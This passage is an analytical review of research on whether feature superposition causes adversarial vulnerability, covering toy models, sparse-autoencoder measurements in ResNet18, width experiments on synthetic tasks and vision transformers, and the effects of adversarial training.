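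Gorton and Lewis attacked each model with changes of up to 10% of the average L2 norm of the inputs, and compared the damage with that in a model without superposition. Vulnerability mostly rose with the number of features per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99 under the worst-case attack that Elhage and colleagues designed. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the original toy-model work found a more than threefold rise in vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis varied superposition by making features sparser, which also changes the inputs, so their experiment does not isolate the effect of superposition. They argue that sparser inputs should make attacks harder, because fewer ReLU units are active, and that the true effect is therefore larger, if anything.

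For the third line of evidence, they trained new toy models on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these models had fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable than models trained only on clean inputs. In one pair they examined closely, the average overlap between features was about twice as high in the model trained without attacked inputs.

However, the adversarially trained models were often more robust than their superposition would predict, so the training must also help in some other way. It might shorten the feature directions. If every direction became 10% shorter, the measure of superposition would fall by 19%, even though the network still stored every feature. The readings would also respond 19% less to any change in the input. A single change in the weights could therefore lower both the measured superposition and the vulnerability without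 one causing the other.

### The dip for opposite pairs

A sharp drop interrupts the rise in vulnerability at the point where the toy models store features in opposite pairs, like the +1 and −1 in the smallest example. Gorton and Lewis report this drop but do not explain it.

A likely explanation is that each feature in an opposite pair overlaps only with its partner, and the overlap is negative. Raising the partner pushes the target's reading below zero, where the ReLU removes it, so an attacker can't use the partner to make an absent target appear. Nor are there many small overlaps that an attacker could combine. An attacker can still weaken a feature that is present, since raising the partner by 0.1 lowers a reading of 0.8 to 0.7. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly, but the dip itself shows that vulnerability depends on how the features are arranged as well as on the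 number of features per dimension.

### Indirect measurements in ResNet18

The fourth line of evidence comes from ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet. Nobody has a list of the features in such a network, so Gorton and Lewis could not count them. They instead used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that reconstruct a layer's activations by combining a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They reasoned that more superposition would make the activations harder to reconstruct.

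Gorton and Lewis compared a standard network with three adversarially trained ones, using L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. When an autoencoder could use only 8, 16 or 32 directions at a time, it reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis write that they have no hypothesis for what could lower the error other than less overlap between feature directions.

Adversarial training could lower an autoencoder's error without changing superposition if it makes a network's activations vary mostly along a few directions. Any autoencoder can reconstruct such activations fairly well from a few dictionary entries, however many features the network stores. Adversarial training seems to have this effect in a language model. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, continued training GPT-2 Small with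 and without attacks on its word representations. The autoencoder's error was 2.65% lower for the adversarially trained model, and 26% fewer dictionary features were active on a task about identifying the indirect object of a sentence. The activations also varied along fewer main directions as the adversarial training became stronger. Elimadi reasonably treats this as further evidence of simpler representations, but it could also explain the drop in the autoencoder's error.

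Gorton and Lewis also counted the active dictionary directions on clean and attacked images. In the last stage of ResNet18, PGD raised the average count from 126 to 351, while a single-step attack raised it only to 128. We would expect the PGD increase if attacks work by activating many overlapping features, but we might also expect it if PGD pushes activations into an unusual state that the autoencoder has never reconstructed. Pushing the activations equally far in a random direction would help distinguish these explanations.

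### Predicting attacks from the arrangement of features

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues make the narrower claim that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples but not necessary. They look for a mechanism that predicts which changes to an input will fool the network. The paper first appeared in October 2025 under another title.

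Their artificial task gives the network several numbers as evidence for each class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. The network must pass this evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. Because they know the totals, they can recompute the correct class after any attack, and they don't count a change that alters it as an adversarial example.

For this linear network, the L2 attack that most increases the target class's lead over the original class changes each input i in proportion to

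vᵢ · (w_target − w_original)

where vᵢ is the direction in which the layer stores input i and each w is the direction along which it reads a class. Take three classes in two dimensions, with one input each. Class 1 has the direction (1, 0), class 2 has (0, 1), and the network stores and reads each class along the same direction. If class 3 has the direction (0.71, 0.71), an attack from class 1 to class 2 leaves the input for class 3 alone. If class 3 has the direction (0.71, −0.71) instead, the attack lowers its input by 1.41 units for every unit by which it raises the input for class 2. The attack's largest single change is then to the input of a class that is neither the original nor the target.

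The changes found by PGD closely matched this formula, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This match is weaker evidence for superposition than it seems, because the formula is the gradient of the logit gap, which a gradient attack follows in any linear network, whether or not its feature directions overlap.

Changing the width of the layer is a better test. Stevinson and colleagues measured robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.2:

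| Width of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Along each row, the number of classes rises with the crowding, and more classes could make the task harder by themselves. But robust accuracy was 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions and only 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions, so crowding matters far more here than the number of classes. When the layer had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at all. (The robust accuracies for one class per dimension are below 100% presumably because they also count ordinary mistakes and changes that altered the correct answer.)

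### How the data fix the arrangement

Sparsity determines how much overlap a network can tolerate, and correlations in the data determine which features overlap. Two features that are often active together would often interfere if their directions overlapped, so training tends to move those directions towards right angles. Stevinson and colleagues trained ten networks with different seeds on each of three kinds of data, then tried each network's attacks on the others.

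| Correlation between inputs | Similarity of arrangement across seeds | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 5% |
| Inputs active in pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| All classes follow one cycle | 0.92 | 98% |

The similarities are for six classes in two dimensions. When inputs are uncorrelated, many arrangements work equally well and each seed produces a different one, so an attack that exploits one network's overlaps usually fails on another. When inputs are strongly correlated, nearly every network learns the same arrangement and has the same weaknesses.

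Crawford and colleagues identified "bugs", which are adversarial examples that hardly affect other networks trained in the same way. Some of these might be attacks on overlaps that only one seed produces. Comparing how feature directions are arranged in the attacked network and in the ensemble could test this.

Image classifiers trained from scratch also arrive at similar arrangements. The pattern of overlaps between classes correlated at 0.80 or more across seeds, and the cat class ended up close to the dog class. The pattern disappeared in a network that was pretrained on millions of other images and made almost no mistakes on CIFAR-10. Its classes were about evenly spaced, in an order that differed between seeds. The arrangement seems to reflect which classes a network tends to confuse. It may help explain why attacks so often change a prediction from cat to dog, although the similarity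 between cat and dog images could cause both the overlap and the confusion.

### Vision transformers with a narrow layer

To test the mechanism on real images, Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the last layer of vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of small patches. They tested these on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and a ResNet-50 on a fourth dataset. For each successful attack, they measured how strongly the pixel changes pushed towards each class, and correlated this with the push predicted from the class directions. They left out the original and target classes because including them would have raised the correlation automatically.

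The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results under PGD at ε = 2/255. The attack success rate is calculated from the two accuracies. The average overlaps come from a separate evaluation of the same design.

| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Average overlap between classes | Correlation with prediction | Accuracy, unmodified | Accuracy, attacked | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 80% |
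| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 85% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 85% |

The correlations show that overlaps in the last layer influence how an attack changes the logits of other classes. For example, an attack that changed the prediction from truck to car also lowered the horse logit and raised the ship logit. Much of this follows from the last layer being linear. Once an attack moves the activations towards the car direction and away from the truck direction, the overlaps determine how every other logit changes. The activations also have only two dimensions, so there are few other ways they can move.

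The attack success rates are more informative about whether overlap causes the vulnerability, and they don't support that explanation. Overlap is five times higher in the narrowest layer than in the widest, yet attacks succeed slightly less often with the narrowest layer. Stevinson and colleagues find that accuracy on blurred and noisy images falls along with ordinary accuracy while accuracy under attack stays flat, and conclude that the vulnerability is not a general effect of reduced capacity. That may be right, but the flat accuracy under attack also suggests that overlap between classes in the last layer is not what makes these networks vulnerable. With ten dimensions for ten classes, the layer can represent every class without overlap, and 85% of attacks still succeed.

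Superposition in the earlier layers, where the features are unknown, could still cause failures. The attack budget may also be too large to reveal differences between the networks, since most attacks succeed at every width. Measuring each image's margin would detect smaller differences. The ResNet-50 versions would suit this test better, because their accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 images stays between 94.5% and 97.2% at every width.

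Heavy weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had a similar effect without an artificial narrow layer. As the penalty rose, the number of dimensions that the CIFAR-10 transformers effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation with the predicted pattern rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues warn that ordinary regularisation may therefore create vulnerabilities. The correlation describes the pattern of successful attacks, though, so a higher correlation doesn't mean that more attacks succeed.

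### Whether adversarial training changes both separately

Gorton and Lewis treat the fall in superposition after adversarial training as evidence that superposition causes adversarial failures. But adversarial training may instead discard fragile features. This would improve robustness directly, and it would also reduce superposition because the network would have fewer features to store.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) supports the first half of this account. It repeats the toy experiment with the same 100 features and 20 hidden units, and again finds less superposition after adversarial training. It then strengthens 30 features by multiplying their values by 6 and weakens the other 70 by multiplying theirs by 0.2. Adversarial training discarded exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested, while standard training kept all 100 features at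 the two highest levels.

In Elimadi's interpretation, the network abandons non-robust features, so it has fewer features to represent and needs less superposition. This explains why superposition falls, but it doesn't show that the fall makes the network robust. Also, at the highest sparsity, the attack budget works out to about five times the value of an active weak feature, so an attacker could easily erase or invent one even if it overlapped with no other feature.

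A simple control would be to repeat the experiment with 100 hidden units, enough to store every feature at right angles to the others. If adversarial training still discards the same 70 features, overlap is not the reason. If it keeps them, interference from overlap must be part of the reason it discarded them before.

Adversarial training does not always reduce the number of features, however. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate an effective number of features from a sparse autoencoder. They work out each dictionary feature's share p of the total activation and compute

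F = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Four features with equal shares give F = 4. Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give F = 2.6, because one feature dominates. Dividing F by the number of units gives the measure of superposition.

Adversarial training raised the effective number of features to as much as twice its original level on tasks with two classes, but could lower that number by up to 60% on tasks with ten. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost features while the deeper ones gained many. Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks with spare capacity gain features that defend against attacks, while networks without it have to lose some. They say this contradicts the idea that superposition causes vulnerability.

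This result contradicts the simple hypothesis that a more robust network must always have less superposition. The arrangement of features may still matter more than the amount of superposition, as the dip for opposite pairs suggests. The result need not conflict with Gorton and Lewis's ResNet18 result, because their networks had to distinguish 1,000 classes and may have had little spare capacity. Both studies also depend on autoencoders. The feature count in Bereska and colleagues' method varies with the autoencoder's sparsity penalty, and a fixed penalty is relatively weaker when the activations are larger. A change in scale could therefore look like a change in the number of features unless the activations are standardised first.

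### Fragile features or crowded storage

The non-robust feature account attributes fragility to patterns in the data, which would remain fragile however the network stored them. Under the superposition account, a feature that is not inherently fragile can become so because its direction overlaps with those of other features. Stevinson and colleagues write that the same feature could then be robust in one arrangement and brittle in another.

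In simple settings, each cause is enough on its own to produce adversarial examples. The width experiment on the artificial task is the best evidence for superposition, because every input is genuinely informative about the class and the adversarial examples disappear once every class has its own dimension. The linear classifier from the opening section shows that superposition isn't necessary. With two classes, it uses a single direction, so no directions overlap, but thousands of weak inputs still add up to a wrong decision.

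To separate the accounts in a real network, researchers would have to reduce the overlap between features throughout the network while checking that it still uses the same features. If the margins grew, that would strongly support the superposition account. If they stayed the same, the fragility would have to come from the features themselves or from some other cause. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they had no way to control superposition in real networks, so their suggestion that it may be the primary cause goes well beyond their evidence. The experiments on transformers with a narrow layer come closest to this test, but they cover only that layer, where less overlap did not clearly improve robustness. Shi and colleagues, who reviewed this work in September 2026, likewise conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that how common or necessary the mechanism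 is in deep networks remains unresolved.
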